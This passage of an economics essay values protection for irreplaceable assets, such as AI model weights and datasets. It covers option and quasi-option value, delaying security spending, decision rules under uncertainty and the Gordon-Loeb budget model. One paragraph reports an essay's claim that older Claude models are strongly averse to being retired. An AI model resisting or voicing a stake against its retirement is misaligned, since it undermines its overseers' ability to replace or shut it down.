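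The option price of protection is clearly higher than the expected ransom in one important case, when the owner is risk-averse and the measure removes the risk of loss completely. By the definition of the ransom, losing the asset is exactly as bad as keeping it and getting a bill for *R*. An unprotected owner is therefore in the same position as someone who is sure to keep the asset but has a probability *p* of receiving that bill. A risk-averse person would pay more than *p* × *R* to remove that risk. Richard Bishop published a result of this kind in 1982. Graham-Tomasi and Myers (1989), in *On Supply Side Option Value*, restate it with its conditions, which are that the owner's income is certain and that only the supply of the good is in doubt.

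Freeman later pointed out that the result can fail when a project leaves some risk behind, as many do. A developer might value its weights only for the $5 billion in future profit they will bring, have another $10 billion, and be unable to buy insurance. If its utility is the logarithm of its total wealth, it would pay $60.7 million to reduce the probability of loss from 1% to zero, which is more than the expected loss of $50 million. But if the loss is otherwise certain, it would pay only $40.6 million to reduce the probability to 99%. It would still almost certainly lose the $5 billion, and would then have to pay for the measure out of the remaining $10 billion.

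In *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) thinks the sign of option value (option price minus expected surplus) has little theoretical interest, because option price is the right measure, but is useful in practice. Expected surplus is usually easier to estimate. If option value is known to be positive, a project that passes the test on expected surplus is certainly worth doing, and one that fails may still be worth doing. A developer can use the expected ransom in the same way when a measure removes a risk altogether.

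In 1981 Daniel Graham, Cook's co-author, shifted the question to how people would pay. An owner can pay different amounts in different outcomes. *Cost-Benefit Analysis under Uncertainty*, Graham's 1984 reply to two critics, gives the example of a dam that farmers finance partly through water charges, so that they pay more in dry years, when the dam is worth more to them. Where people face separate risks and payments can vary with the outcome, Graham recommends the set of payments with the largest expected value. Where similar people face a shared risk and the cost is fixed, he recommends the option price.

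Security spending looks more like Graham's second case, because guards and monitoring systems cost the same whether or not a theft occurs, and few suppliers refund their fees after one. The choice makes no difference to the directors in the running example, since an extra dollar is worth the same to them with or without the weights.

The textbook chapter *Option Price and Option Value* (2017) reports that economists now generally regard the option price as the correct measure, but that analysts almost always calculate expected surplus. For ordinary goods, the difference may be small. Kling (1993), in *An assessment of the empirical magnitude of option values for environment goods*, used simulations and estimates of the demand for recreation, and found that uncertainty about prices and incomes produced option values that were generally a small percentage of expected surplus. In the running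 example, option value is 38% of the expected ransom, but the ransom is half the payer's wealth, and few people would pay that much for recreation.

### What missing insurance adds

The fire engine example that Cook and Graham use to separate protection from insurance comes from Zeckhauser's paper. In the original version, a hundred people each have a $10,000 house and $10,000 in other wealth, and exactly one house burns down every year.

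With logarithmic utility, each owner would pay up to $138.15 a year to avoid this risk, or $13,815 in total, so without insurance they would rent the engine for $12,000. An insurance pool that charges each owner $100 is better if it costs less than $2,000 a year to run.

Cook and Graham count only $10,000 of the $13,815 as the value of protection. The rest is what the owners would pay to spread the risk, which the pool does more cheaply. Their definition of *V* therefore assumes that fair insurance exists. An owner without such insurance should add the value of avoiding an uninsured loss, and may be right to buy protection that an insured owner would refuse.

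Zeckhauser's homeowners and the directors of the AI developer would both pay 0.69% of their wealth to remove a 1% risk of loss. The homeowners would lose half their wealth, and the directors would find their loss just as bad. If fair insurance were available, the homeowners would pay only 0.5% to remove the risk, but the directors would still pay 0.69% because no payout would help them. For the purely financial costs of a loss, such as retraining, a developer should check the price of insurance before paying extra for protection.

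Pooling also works only if the members do not all lose at once. In another of Zeckhauser's examples, a fire may destroy one house, ten or fifty. The owners would accept a surcharge of up to 38.1% over the expected payout to insure against fires that destroy one house, but only 33.9% for fires that destroy ten and 17.2% for fires that destroy fifty. If every fire destroyed the whole community, the pool would be useless and the owners should rent the engine. AI developers that pooled the risk of theft would have the same problem if they all relied on the same software and a thief found a flaw in it.

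### When the starting risk matters

A cut from 2% to 1% and a cut from 51% to 50% are the same size, but an owner may not value them equally. If the owner has no insurance, the rate for a small cut is

(Ub(*W*) − Ua(*W*)) / (*p* × Ua′(*W*) + (1 − *p*) × Ub′(*W*))

The denominator is the average usefulness of an extra dollar. If an extra dollar is equally useful with and without the asset, this average does not depend on *p*, so the directors in the running example would pay $69.1 million for any one-point cut in risk, whatever the initial risk.

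If money is more useful after a loss, the owner will pay less for the same reduction in risk when the loss is more likely to begin with. The uninsured developer that cares only about profit would pay $60.7 million to cut the chance of loss from 1% to zero, $48.7 million to cut it from 50% to 49%, and $40.6 million to cut it from 100% to 99%.

The opposite happens when money is of little use after the loss, as for a patient with no heirs who is likely to die. Zeckhauser describes a disease that kills 80% of sufferers. One treatment would halve the risk and another would remove it. A patient might pay hardly any more for the complete cure, because either treatment would be worth nearly everything the patient has. But if nobody yet knows which member of a large community has the disease, the members would together pay about twice as much for the complete cure as for the partial one. (The printed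 text has the two treatments the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

Cook and Graham prove that, with fair insurance, *V* rises with the risk of loss when comparing owners who are equally well off. An owner with a higher risk needs more wealth to be as well off as one with a lower risk, and would spend some of that extra wealth on protection. The result does not show whether *V* rises or falls with risk for a single owner whose wealth stays the same.

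### Whether a company should be risk-averse

All these gaps depend on the owner caring more about a dollar in some circumstances than in others. Shareholders with many different investments have little reason to. Suppose a million people own equal shares of the developer that cares only about profit, and each has total wealth of $500,000. Losing the weights costs the company $5 billion, or $5,000 per owner. With logarithmic utility, each owner would pay $50.25 to remove a 1% chance of this loss, slightly more than the average loss of $50. Together they would pay about $50.2 million, compared with $60.7 million if one person owned the whole company.

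Reiling and Anderson credit the general point to Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, who showed in 1970 that the cost of bearing a risk is close to zero when enough people share it. Graham-Tomasi and Myers prove that the different measures of a project's value coincide if an extra dollar is worth the same whatever happens. Directors who act only for shareholders for whom this is true can ignore *V* and *C* and use the expected ransom.

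For a large company with many shareholders, this is mostly right about the financial part of a loss. But it assumes that the loss is unrelated to the shareholders' other finances. Graham notes that when a risk is shared widely, people value small gains and losses in proportion to their size, but may still count some outcomes more heavily than others. If thieves copied the model weights of every leading developer at once, share prices might fall across the industry, and the lost money would matter more to shareholders than usual.

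Financial distress makes the loss larger. Customers may leave a supplier that looks likely to fail, lenders may ask for higher interest, and engineers may take other jobs. If this costs the developer another $1 billion on top of $5 billion in lost profit, the ransom is $6 billion and a one-point cut in risk is worth $60 million. But *R*, *V* and *C* are still equal for a risk-neutral company, so the directors only need to include the extra cost in the estimate.

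Limits on borrowing can make even a company with risk-neutral shareholders behave as if it were risk-averse. Suppose a loss would cost a developer $2 billion that it could not borrow, forcing it to cancel $2 billion of projects worth $1.30 for every dollar they cost. Removing a 1% risk of that loss is then worth $26 million to the developer instead of $20 million. Fair insurance would bring the figure back to $20 million, since the payout would save the projects. The figure would also be $20 million if the developer were already so short of cash that every dollar spent on security today meant giving up a similar project. A shortage of cash is therefore a reason to spend more on protection only if the shortage would come after the loss.

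Non-financial aims are harder to dismiss on the grounds that shareholders are diversified. Having more shareholders reduces each one's share of a financial loss, but if criminals use a stolen model to shut down hospitals, it doesn't reduce the harm to patients, some of whom may be shareholders. Whether directors may spend shareholders' money to prevent such harm depends on the law and on what the company has promised, not on expected utility theory.

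Caring about such harm does not by itself make *V* differ from *R*, though. Directors who put a fixed price of $3 billion on the harm and are otherwise risk-neutral have a ransom of $8 billion, and they should pay up to $80 million for a one-point cut in risk, which equals the cut in expected ransom. That method gives too low a figure only if they would give up more to prevent the harm when the company is richer, as the directors in the running example would. That seems likely if they take the harm seriously, and it matters most for a company whose ransom is already close to everything it has.

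## Losses that cannot be undone and risks that cannot be estimated

The option price suits an owner who knows the probabilities and must accept or refuse a protective measure today. Many decisions about irreplaceable assets can wait. A developer can delete an old dataset now or wait until next year, when it may know more about what the data are worth, but it cannot undo the deletion. In other cases, such as theft by a new kind of attacker, the developer may have no usable estimate of the probability.

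### Keeping an asset in order to learn more

Economists who assess a plan to clear a forest or flood a valley often compare the average benefits of going ahead with the average benefits of never doing so. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that this comparison leaves out the owner's option to preserve the place for now and decide later, with better information. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value that this option gives to preservation "quasi-option value".

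Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument with two periods. In the first, the owner either keeps the asset or destroys it, and destruction is permanent. An owner who keeps it chooses again in the second period. Let B2(keep, θ) and B2(destroy, θ) be the benefits of each choice in the second period, where θ stands for whatever the owner does not yet know. An owner who will never learn θ can only choose the action that is better on average. An owner who learns θ first can choose the better action in each case. The quasi-option value is the difference:

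QOV = E[max(B2(keep, θ), B2(destroy, θ))] − max(E[B2(keep, θ)], E[B2(destroy, θ)])

E is the probability-weighted average over all possible values of θ. The difference can't be negative, because an owner who has learned θ can ignore it. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, unlike most gaps between the option price and the expected ransom.

Suppose keeping an old dataset costs a developer $3 million a year, including licences and maintenance staff. In a year, the developer will know whether a planned product needs the dataset. There is a 10% chance that it will be worth $50 million and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing. To use it, the developer would have to keep it for a second year.

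If the developer commits now to two years of storage, it pays $6 million for an average benefit of $5 million and loses $1 million. Deleting the data today costs nothing and gains nothing, so deletion looks better. But the developer could also keep the data for one year and then decide. It would pay $3 million for certain, and with a 10% chance it would go on to gain another $47 million:

−3 + 0.1 × (50 − 3) = $1.7 million

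The first term in the formula is $4.7 million. The second is the average gain from storing the data for the second year without knowing what they are worth, which is $2 million, so the quasi-option value is $2.7 million. All of it comes from the 90% chance that the developer will save the second year's $3 million.

The figures of $2.7 million and $1.7 million measure different things. The first is quasi-option value, which Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains as the value of learning to an owner who is going to keep the asset for now anyway. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define option value as the gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with the best once-and-for-all choice. Here that choice is deletion, which is worth nothing, so their figure is $1.7 million. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* uses its title term for Dixit and Pindyck's measure. Hanemann (1989),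 in *Information and the concept of option value*, also distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

Both measures lead to the same decision if the developer uses them correctly. Deletion is $1 million better than a two-year commitment, but it gives up $2.7 million of quasi-option value, so the developer should keep the data for now. With the other measure, any positive figure is a reason to wait. Adding the two figures would count the same benefit twice. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) argues that quasi-option value has little use in applied work, while Traeger thinks quasi-option value shows the trade-offs more clearly.

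A positive quasi-option value does not always justify keeping an asset. If the chance of finding a use for the data were 5%, the quasi-option value would be $2.35 million, but keeping the data for a year would lose $650,000 on average. The developer should keep them for a year if the chance is above 6.4%, but committing to two years would be justified only above 12%. If it took two years instead of one to find out whether the data had a use, keeping them would lose $1.3 million on average, even with a 10% chance.

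Quasi-option value also depends on the developer being able to learn more about the asset, since, as the OECD points out, delay gains nothing if the owner's ignorance is permanent. An archived dataset that nobody ever examines has no quasi-option value, however uncertain its worth.

It is an open question how large the effect is in practice. Fisher and Hanemann worked through a partly hypothetical case about a mountainous area of Mexico that is home to a wild relative of maize, which plant breeders might use to create maize that grows back every year. The future benefits of developing the area averaged $3.1 billion, against $0.76 billion for preserving it, but there was still a quasi-option value of $328 million. Development today was worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which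 uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. However, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay for the clean-up.

The original result covers all-or-nothing choices and cases where the benefits are proportional to how much the owner keeps. But a developer could delete nine tenths of a dataset, and the remaining tenth might not provide a tenth of the benefits. Some economists have argued that the prospect of learning might then lead an owner to keep less. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find that such exceptions exist but think they are special cases and probably unimportant in practice.

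### Why it can pay to delay protection

Spending on protection can be irreversible too. A developer that builds a secure facility and then finds that it didn't need one can't get its money back. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) retells an example that Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn published in 2003. A company can hire security consultants for $1 million a year, with no refunds. The consultants would save the company either $40,000 or $200,000 a month by preventing breaches. Both amounts are equally likely, and the company will know after one month which is correct.

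If the company hires the consultants now, it gains $440,000 on average over the year. If it waits a month and hires them only if the savings are high, it gains $600,000 on average. Waiting gives up an average of $120,000 in first-month savings, but it avoids a 50% chance of spending $1 million to save only $440,000 over the other eleven months, which is worth $280,000 on average. Waiting is therefore better by $160,000.

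Gordon and colleagues think that this helps explain why many companies invest in security only after a breach. After the American retailer Target discovered a major breach in December 2013, it announced that it would speed up a planned $100 million investment in chip-enabled payment cards.

Waiting is valuable here only because the fee is sunk, meaning the company can't recover it. If the consultants charged a twelfth of the fee each month and the company could dismiss them at any time, it should hire them at once, because their first month would save $120,000 on average and cost about $83,000.

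Better information also weakens the case for delay. Suppose the company joins a group of similar firms that share details of their breaches, and can then predict with 85% accuracy whether its savings will be high. It should hire the consultants immediately if it predicts high savings and wait a month otherwise, which brings the average gain to $646,000. Hiring immediately on a prediction of high savings makes sense if the accuracy is above 72%.

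The breaches in this example cost only money, and the company can recover from them. If it might lose an irreplaceable asset while it waits, the comparison changes. Let *K* be the sunk cost of a protective measure and *s* the chance that the owner will learn that the measure is not worth buying. Let *v* be the harm that the measure would still prevent in that case, and *h* the average harm that it would prevent during the wait. Leaving interest aside, the owner should wait if

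*s* × (*K* − *v*) > *h*

The consultants fit this formula with *s* at 0.5, *K* at $1 million, *v* at $440,000 and *h* at $120,000. For an irreplaceable asset, *h* includes the protection value *V* multiplied by the reduction in the probability of loss during the wait. For example, the developer whose *V* for its model weights is $6.93 billion can build a $100 million facility now or next year, and there is a 30% chance that a new model will have made the facility useless by then. Waiting saves $30 million on average, so the developer should build now if the facility would lower the probability of losing the weights over the coming year by more than 0.43 percentage points.

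Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs the two kinds of irreversibility against each other in a model of pollution. A government can spend $2 billion now to end emissions of a pollutant, or wait ten years to learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of damage a year. Acting now is $0.5 billion better than never acting, so it would be the right choice under a conventional analysis. But waiting saves $1.33 billion on average, partly because the government may never need to spend the money, while the extra pollution does $1.24 billion of harm. Waiting is therefore slightly better than acting now.

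This calculation assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. If only 1% disappears, the damage is harder to undo, the harm from waiting rises to $1.49 billion and the government should act now.

More uncertainty has the opposite effect in Pindyck's model. If the damage per ton will turn out to be either nothing or $40, the average is the same as before, but waiting is now better by about $0.5 billion. This is because the government will act in ten years if the damage is high, whether it is $30 or $40, but would waste even more money by acting early if the damage turns out to be nothing. More uncertainty favors waiting only while the average stays the same. If new evidence makes the worst case worse and leaves the best case unchanged, the cost of waiting rises.

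So delay makes most sense for expensive, specialised measures when the owner will soon know more and is unlikely to lose the asset in the meantime. The owner should act at once if the loss would be permanent and could happen while it waits, or if it can cancel the measure later at little cost. Often it can protect the asset temporarily while it decides on the larger measure. For example, a developer could restrict access to its weights for three months while it works out whether it needs the $100 million facility.

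### Deleting, publishing and retiring

For most old data, the cost of waiting is an annual bill that the developer can stop paying at any time, so the sunk-cost argument hardly applies. The developer should review its old data each year and assign someone to find out whether the data have a use. But privacy law can require the developer to delete personal data regardless of their quasi-option value, and stored data can be stolen.

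Publishing weights is much harder to reverse than withholding them, because a developer can publish withheld weights next year but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Suppose that publication would bring benefits of $40 million this year and $60 million later, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will find a dangerous use for the model that does $500 million of harm. Publishing now gains $50 million on average. If a year of testing would reveal any dangerous use, waiting gains $54 million on average, since there is a 90% chance that the developer will publish safely and receive the later $60 million. The quasi-option value is $44 million, slightly more than the $40 million that the developer gives up by waiting.

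However, the tests would have to catch about 91% of dangerous uses to justify waiting. If they caught only half, waiting would gain $32 million and the developer should publish now. Some uses may become apparent only when outsiders can modify the model freely. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which the information arrives whatever the owner decides. If a developer can learn how people will use its weights only by publishing them, it learns less by waiting. Giving selected testers access to the weights provides some of the same information but raises the risk of theft.

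A company can retire a model and still keep its weights. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's guide for customers who use its Claude models, "retired" means that requests to the model fail. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a low-cost step that avoids "irreversibly closing any doors".

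Storing a model is much cheaper than keeping it in service. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic's operating costs grow roughly in line with the number of models it offers. If storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, a five-terabyte file costs $1,500 a year. By the reasoning in the dataset example, a developer should keep the file for another year if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning that it is worth more than $1.5 million. Guarding the copy may well cost more than storing it.

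Preserving a retired model's weights doesn't remove all the harms and risks of retiring it. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* listed the loss to users who value a particular model, limits on research, and possible risks to safety and model welfare. The company kept Opus 3 available as an exception, but according to The Decoder it has made no similar commitment for future models. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) argues that retiring many older Claude models disrespects them because they are strongly averse to it. Storing the weights does not meet this objection, but it would let the company put the models back in service if researchers came to think that such aversion matters morally.

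Quasi-option value supports keeping the weights each year until there is a good reason to delete them, but it does not by itself support promising to keep them. In the dataset example, keeping the data for one year gained $1.7 million, but committing to keep it for two years lost $1 million. Anthropic's promise must therefore have some other benefit, such as assuring researchers that they will be able to study old models, though storage is so cheap that this benefit can be small. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise lasts only as long as the company, and suggests arranging for somebody else to take over the weights if it closes. That seems right, since a bankrupt developer might lose its weights while nobody is paying attention to them.

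### When nobody knows the odds

Quasi-option value still depends on a probability, such as the 10% chance that the dataset would prove useful. The OECD mentions cases of "pure uncertainty", in which nobody knows the probabilities. It suggests that waiting may help if doing so reveals them, but an owner sometimes has to choose before they are known.

Suppose a developer must decide how to protect its best model's weights for the coming year. With basic controls, a serious attacker would steal the weights, causing a $5 billion loss. Strong controls cost $100 million and would prevent the theft, but an attack would still cause $900 million of disruption. Isolating the weights on machines with no outside connection would prevent any harm from an attack, but the developer would give up $900 million in profit from its customers.

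| Total cost | No serious attack | Serious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | $0 | $5 billion |
| Strong controls | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Isolation | $900 million | $900 million |

The developer should first check how precise its estimate needs to be. On average, basic controls are cheapest if the probability of a serious attack is below 2.4%, isolation is cheapest if it is above 89%, and strong controls are cheapest in between. Experts whose estimates range from 5% to 50% can therefore agree on strong controls without agreeing on the probability. The choice is harder if the estimates fall on both sides of 2.4%, or if nobody trusts them. Economists, statisticians and lawyers have proposed several rules for such cases.

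**Safety first.** The economist A. D. Roy suggested in 1952 that investors care above all about avoiding disaster. In one version of this idea, the decision-maker sets a limit on the probability of ruin and picks the option with the lowest average cost among those that meet it. Suppose a loss of more than $2 billion would ruin the developer, and its directors accept at most a 1% chance of that. Basic controls are the only option that could lead to ruin, so the directors must reject them unless they can show that a serious attack is no more likely than that. Of the remaining options, strong controls have the lowest average cost unless an attack is very likely.

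The main objection to this rule is that it treats all ruinous losses alike, whether $2.1 billion or $200 billion. The objection has little force for the company's own money, since a bankrupt company has nothing more to lose, but harm to others can keep growing long after the company has failed. Directors who care about that harm could also limit the average size of ruinous losses.

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it requires no probabilities. Isolation costs at most $900 million, while strong controls can cost $1 billion, so the rule favors isolation.

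The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that it is irrational to let the worst case decide everything, however unlikely that case is. A developer following maximin here would give up $800 million if no attack came in order to save $100 million if one did, even if the chance of an attack were one in a billion. The philosopher John Rawls had defended the rule only when the probabilities are very uncertain, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept. These conditions don't hold in the table, since the developer could survive a $1 billion loss and would certainly care about losing $800 million. They would come much closer to holding if a theft could lead to mass deaths and isolation cost very little.

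**Minimax regret.** Another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed in 1951 that people choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an outcome and the best they could have achieved in the same circumstances. Without an attack, basic controls are best, and the developer's regret would be $100 million for strong controls and $900 million for isolation. With an attack, isolation is best, and its regret would be $100 million for strong controls and $4.1 billion for basic controls. Strong controls have the smallest maximum regret, at $100 million, so the developer should choose them under this rule.

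The problem with minimizing the largest regret is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose an insurer offers a policy with a premium of $1.9 billion and a payout of $2.9 billion after an attack. Strong controls with this policy would cost $2 billion without an attack and nothing with one. The developer would not choose this combination, because its largest regret is $2 billion. But the policy lowers the best possible cost after an attack to zero, which raises the largest regret for strong controls alone to $1 billion. Isolation still has a largest regret of $900 million, so the developer should switch to isolation even though it has turned the policy down.

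Defenders of the rule reply that regret is supposed to depend on what else was possible. They can also leave out options that no sensible person would consider. Leaving them out works for the insurance policy, but it lets whoever lists the options influence the choice. The developer should therefore settle the list before anybody calculates the regrets.

**The irreversible-harm precautionary principle.** Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, proposed in 2006 that regulators who can't estimate the likelihood or size of an irreversible harm should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open until they know more. In the table, a theft is irreversible, and both strong controls and isolation would prevent it for a year. Strong controls are cheaper unless an attack is very likely, so the developer should pay the $100 million as a kind of option premium and reassess next year.

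Sunstein recognises that almost every choice is irreversible in some respect. The developer can't recover the $100 million, and under isolation it might lose customers for good. If irreversibility alone justified precaution, the principle would count against every option in the table. Sunstein therefore considers how serious each loss is and how much it would cost to reverse, and weighs the premium against the harm it helps to avoid. This makes the principle more sensible but less definite, because it no longer sets a limit on the premium. It is essentially the argument for quasi-option value without the numbers, and it has the same limitation. If the developer doesn't expect to know more next year, it has no reason to pay for the chance to decide again.

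### Losses with no clear upper limit

These rules take the size of the loss as given. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that for some catastrophes the greater difficulty is knowing how bad they could get. A distribution of losses has a "fat tail" if the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Human height has a thin tail, so planners can ignore the possibility of a person five metres tall. Losses from wars and pandemics have much fatter tails.

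Weitzman's main example was climate change. Nobody has observed extreme global warming, so scientists estimate its effects from limited evidence. They are unsure even how widely the possible outcomes vary, and allowing for this makes the tail fatter. Under a common type of utility function, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get closer to having nothing, and it can rise faster than the probabilities fall in a fat tail. The average value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite, so society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for each dollar that is certain to survive the catastrophe. Like *V*, this is a rate of payment, so it can exceed what the payer owns.

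A similar problem can arise without risk aversion. Suppose the theft in the table would do at least $5 billion of harm to the world as a whole, with a 10% chance of more than $50 billion, a 1% chance of more than $500 billion, and so on. Losses between $5 billion and $50 billion add $11.5 billion to the average. Losses between $50 billion and $500 billion are a tenth as likely but ten times as large, so they add another $11.5 billion. Every further range adds the same amount, so the average is infinite. Directors who counted all this harm would reject basic controls even if the chance of an attack were one in a billion.

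Strong controls and isolation would also have infinite average costs if each had even a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The directors could then no longer use average costs to tell which option was best.

William Nordhaus, also a climate economist, objected that Weitzman's result holds only under the special assumptions that the tail is fat enough and that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. But people accept small risks of death every day, and the loss from a theft cannot exceed the value of everything that exists. Weitzman replied that the loss can be capped, but that the answer then depends heavily on the cap, for which there is little evidence. In the example, the average harm from a theft is $16.5 billion with a cap of $50 billion and $39.5 billion with a cap of $5 trillion.

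The cap doesn't always affect the decision. If the chance of a serious attack is 1%, basic controls cost an average of $165 million with the lower cap and $395 million with the higher one, while strong controls cost $109 million. The directors should choose strong controls either way. If the chance is 0.5%, strong controls cost about $105 million and basic controls cost either $83 million or $198 million, so the choice depends on the cap.

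## How much to spend on protection

In most of the examples so far, the owner could buy a protective measure at a fixed price or go without it. Security budgets are usually more flexible. A developer can hire five security engineers or fifty, and each extra one makes a loss slightly less likely, so the developer has to decide how many to hire.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Most research on this question builds on a model that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002 in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. The vulnerability, *v*, is the probability of a breach if the owner adds nothing to its present defences. The loss, *L*, is what a breach would cost. The breach probability function, S(*z*, *v*), gives the probability of a breach once the owner has spent an extra *z* on protection. The owner then chooses *z* to minimise

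Total cost = S(*z*, *v*) × *L* + *z*

The first term is the expected loss that remains, and the second is the money spent on reducing it. Total cost is lowest when the last dollar of spending lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−S′(*z*) × *L* = 1

S′ is the change in the breach probability for each extra dollar spent, and it is negative. If even the first dollar lowers the expected loss by less than a dollar, the owner should spend nothing.

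The model assumes that each extra dollar makes a breach less likely, but by less than the dollar before it, and that enough money can bring the probability as close to zero as the owner likes. It covers a single threat and a single decision. It also assumes that the owner is risk-neutral and that the defences do not affect how often attacks occur.

The model still requires a value for *L*. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later explanation of the model, equates *L* with the value of the information in dollars. For an irreplaceable asset, either the ransom *R* or the protection value *V* could serve as *L*. In the running example, where the developer has $10 billion besides its model weights, *R* is $5 billion and *V* is $6.93 billion.

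Suppose this developer's probability of losing the weights is

0.1 / (1 + 0.02*z*)

where *z* is in millions of dollars. Without extra spending, the probability is 10%. The first $50 million halves it to 5%, and the next $50 million only brings it down to 3.3%. With a loss of $5 billion, the condition for the best *z* becomes (1 + 0.02*z*)² = 10, so the developer should spend $108 million. That lowers the expected loss from $500 million to $158 million. The table gives the best spending for other losses.

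| Loss | Best spending | Share of the initial expected loss | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Nothing | 0% | 10% |
| $2 billion | $50 million | 25% | 5% |
| $5 billion (*R*) | $108 million | 22% | 3.2% |
| $6.93 billion (*V*) | $136 million | 20% | 2.7% |
| $16.93 billion (*V* plus $10 billion of external harm) | $241 million | 14% | 1.7% |

For large losses, justified spending grows more slowly than the value it protects. *V* is 39% higher than *R* but justifies only 26% more spending, because each extra million dollars reduces risk by less than the last. A loss of $20 billion, four times *R*, would justify spending $266 million, about two and a half times what *R* justifies.

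This also makes errors in the valuation less costly. If the directors used *R* when they should have used *V*, they would spend $28 million too little, but their total cost would be only about $5 million above the minimum. Near the best budget, an extra dollar of spending saves almost exactly a dollar of expected loss, so a modest error in either direction adds little to the total cost.

*V* is exact only for small cuts in risk, and a cut from 10% to 2.7% is not small. Maximising the directors' expected utility directly gives a budget of $135 million instead of $136 million, so the error here is negligible. It matters when protection costs a large part of the owner's wealth.

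### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb examined two families of breach functions:

S = *v* / (1 + α*z*)^β and S = *v*^(α*z* + 1)

In both families, α measures how effective spending is, and in the first, β is at least 1. For either family, they found that the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the initial expected loss *vL*. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both authors taught, presented the practical lesson as spending only a small fraction of the expected loss. The developer's function above is in the first family with β equal to 1, which lowers the limit to 25%.

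The second family shows why an owner shouldn't always spend most on its most vulnerable assets. Suppose α is 0.02 and the loss is $5 billion. The best amount to spend is $68 million if the initial probability of a breach is 10%, $256 million if it is 50%, and $1.69 billion if it is 98%. At 99%, the best amount is zero, because the first million would lower the probability by only 0.02 percentage points.

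Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge independently showed that the 37% rule holds for every "log-convex" breach function, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022). In such a function, an extra dollar never removes a larger share of the remaining risk than earlier dollars did.

The proof is short. Let *h* be the share of the remaining risk that the last dollar removes. At the best level of spending, that dollar saves exactly a dollar, so *h* × S × *L* = 1. Earlier dollars each removed at least the share *h*, so S is at most *v* × e^(−*hz*). Together these give

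*z* = *hz* × S × *L* ≤ *hz* × e^(−*hz*) × *vL*

Whatever the value of *x*, *x* × e^(−*x*) is never more than 1/e, so *z* cannot exceed *vL*/e.

The rule fails when later dollars remove a growing share of the remaining risk. Gordon and Loeb had left open whether 1/e was a universal limit. In 2006, Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, answered with the function

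S = *v* × (1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*

where *b* is the cost of complete protection. If *k* is just above 2, the best spending can be almost 50% of the expected loss, and a small change to the function's tail makes it satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. If *k* is close to 1, the best spending can approach 100%, although this requires relaxing a technical condition about smoothness. For example, suppose the expected loss is $500 million, complete protection costs $433 million and *k* is 1.1. The owner should then spend $393 million, or 79% of the expected loss.

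A measure that works only when complete can justify spending most of the expected loss. Suppose a $450 million facility would remove a 10% chance of losing $5 billion, and half a facility would be useless. The expected loss is $500 million, so the owner should spend 90% of it. Some protection for model weights is probably like this. Moving copies to a secure system may achieve little until the last stray copy is gone from the old one.

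For a risk-neutral owner, the only limit on protection spending that always holds is the expected loss. If the owner is not risk-neutral, an expected loss calculated using *R* can set the limit too low, because the option price can exceed the expected ransom.

Willemson also points out that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's families describes a real system. The 37% figure is therefore a poor substitute for asking what the next million dollars would buy. It is more useful as a prompt to justify higher spending. An owner who plans to spend 60% of the expected loss should be able to explain why the last part of the budget removes so much of the remaining risk.

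### Harm to other people

The owner of an asset pays the whole cost of protecting it but may receive only part of the benefit. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concludes that, because cyberattacks also hurt others, companies may rationally invest less in security than would be best for society.

Suppose losing the weights would cause $10 billion of harm to outsiders, which the directors do not count. They choose a budget of $136 million, but the best budget for society is $241 million. Spending the extra $105 million would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $67 million, leaving it $38 million worse off, while outsiders would gain $97 million. Society therefore loses about $59 million when the developer follows its own interests, even though the directors have made no mistake.

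Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou added external harm to the model in 2015 and found that it raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected external harm, under conditions like those of the original rule. The expected external harm is $1 billion before any extra spending, so it could add at most about $370 million. The actual increase is only $105 million because the developer has already bought the most effective protection out of self-interest.

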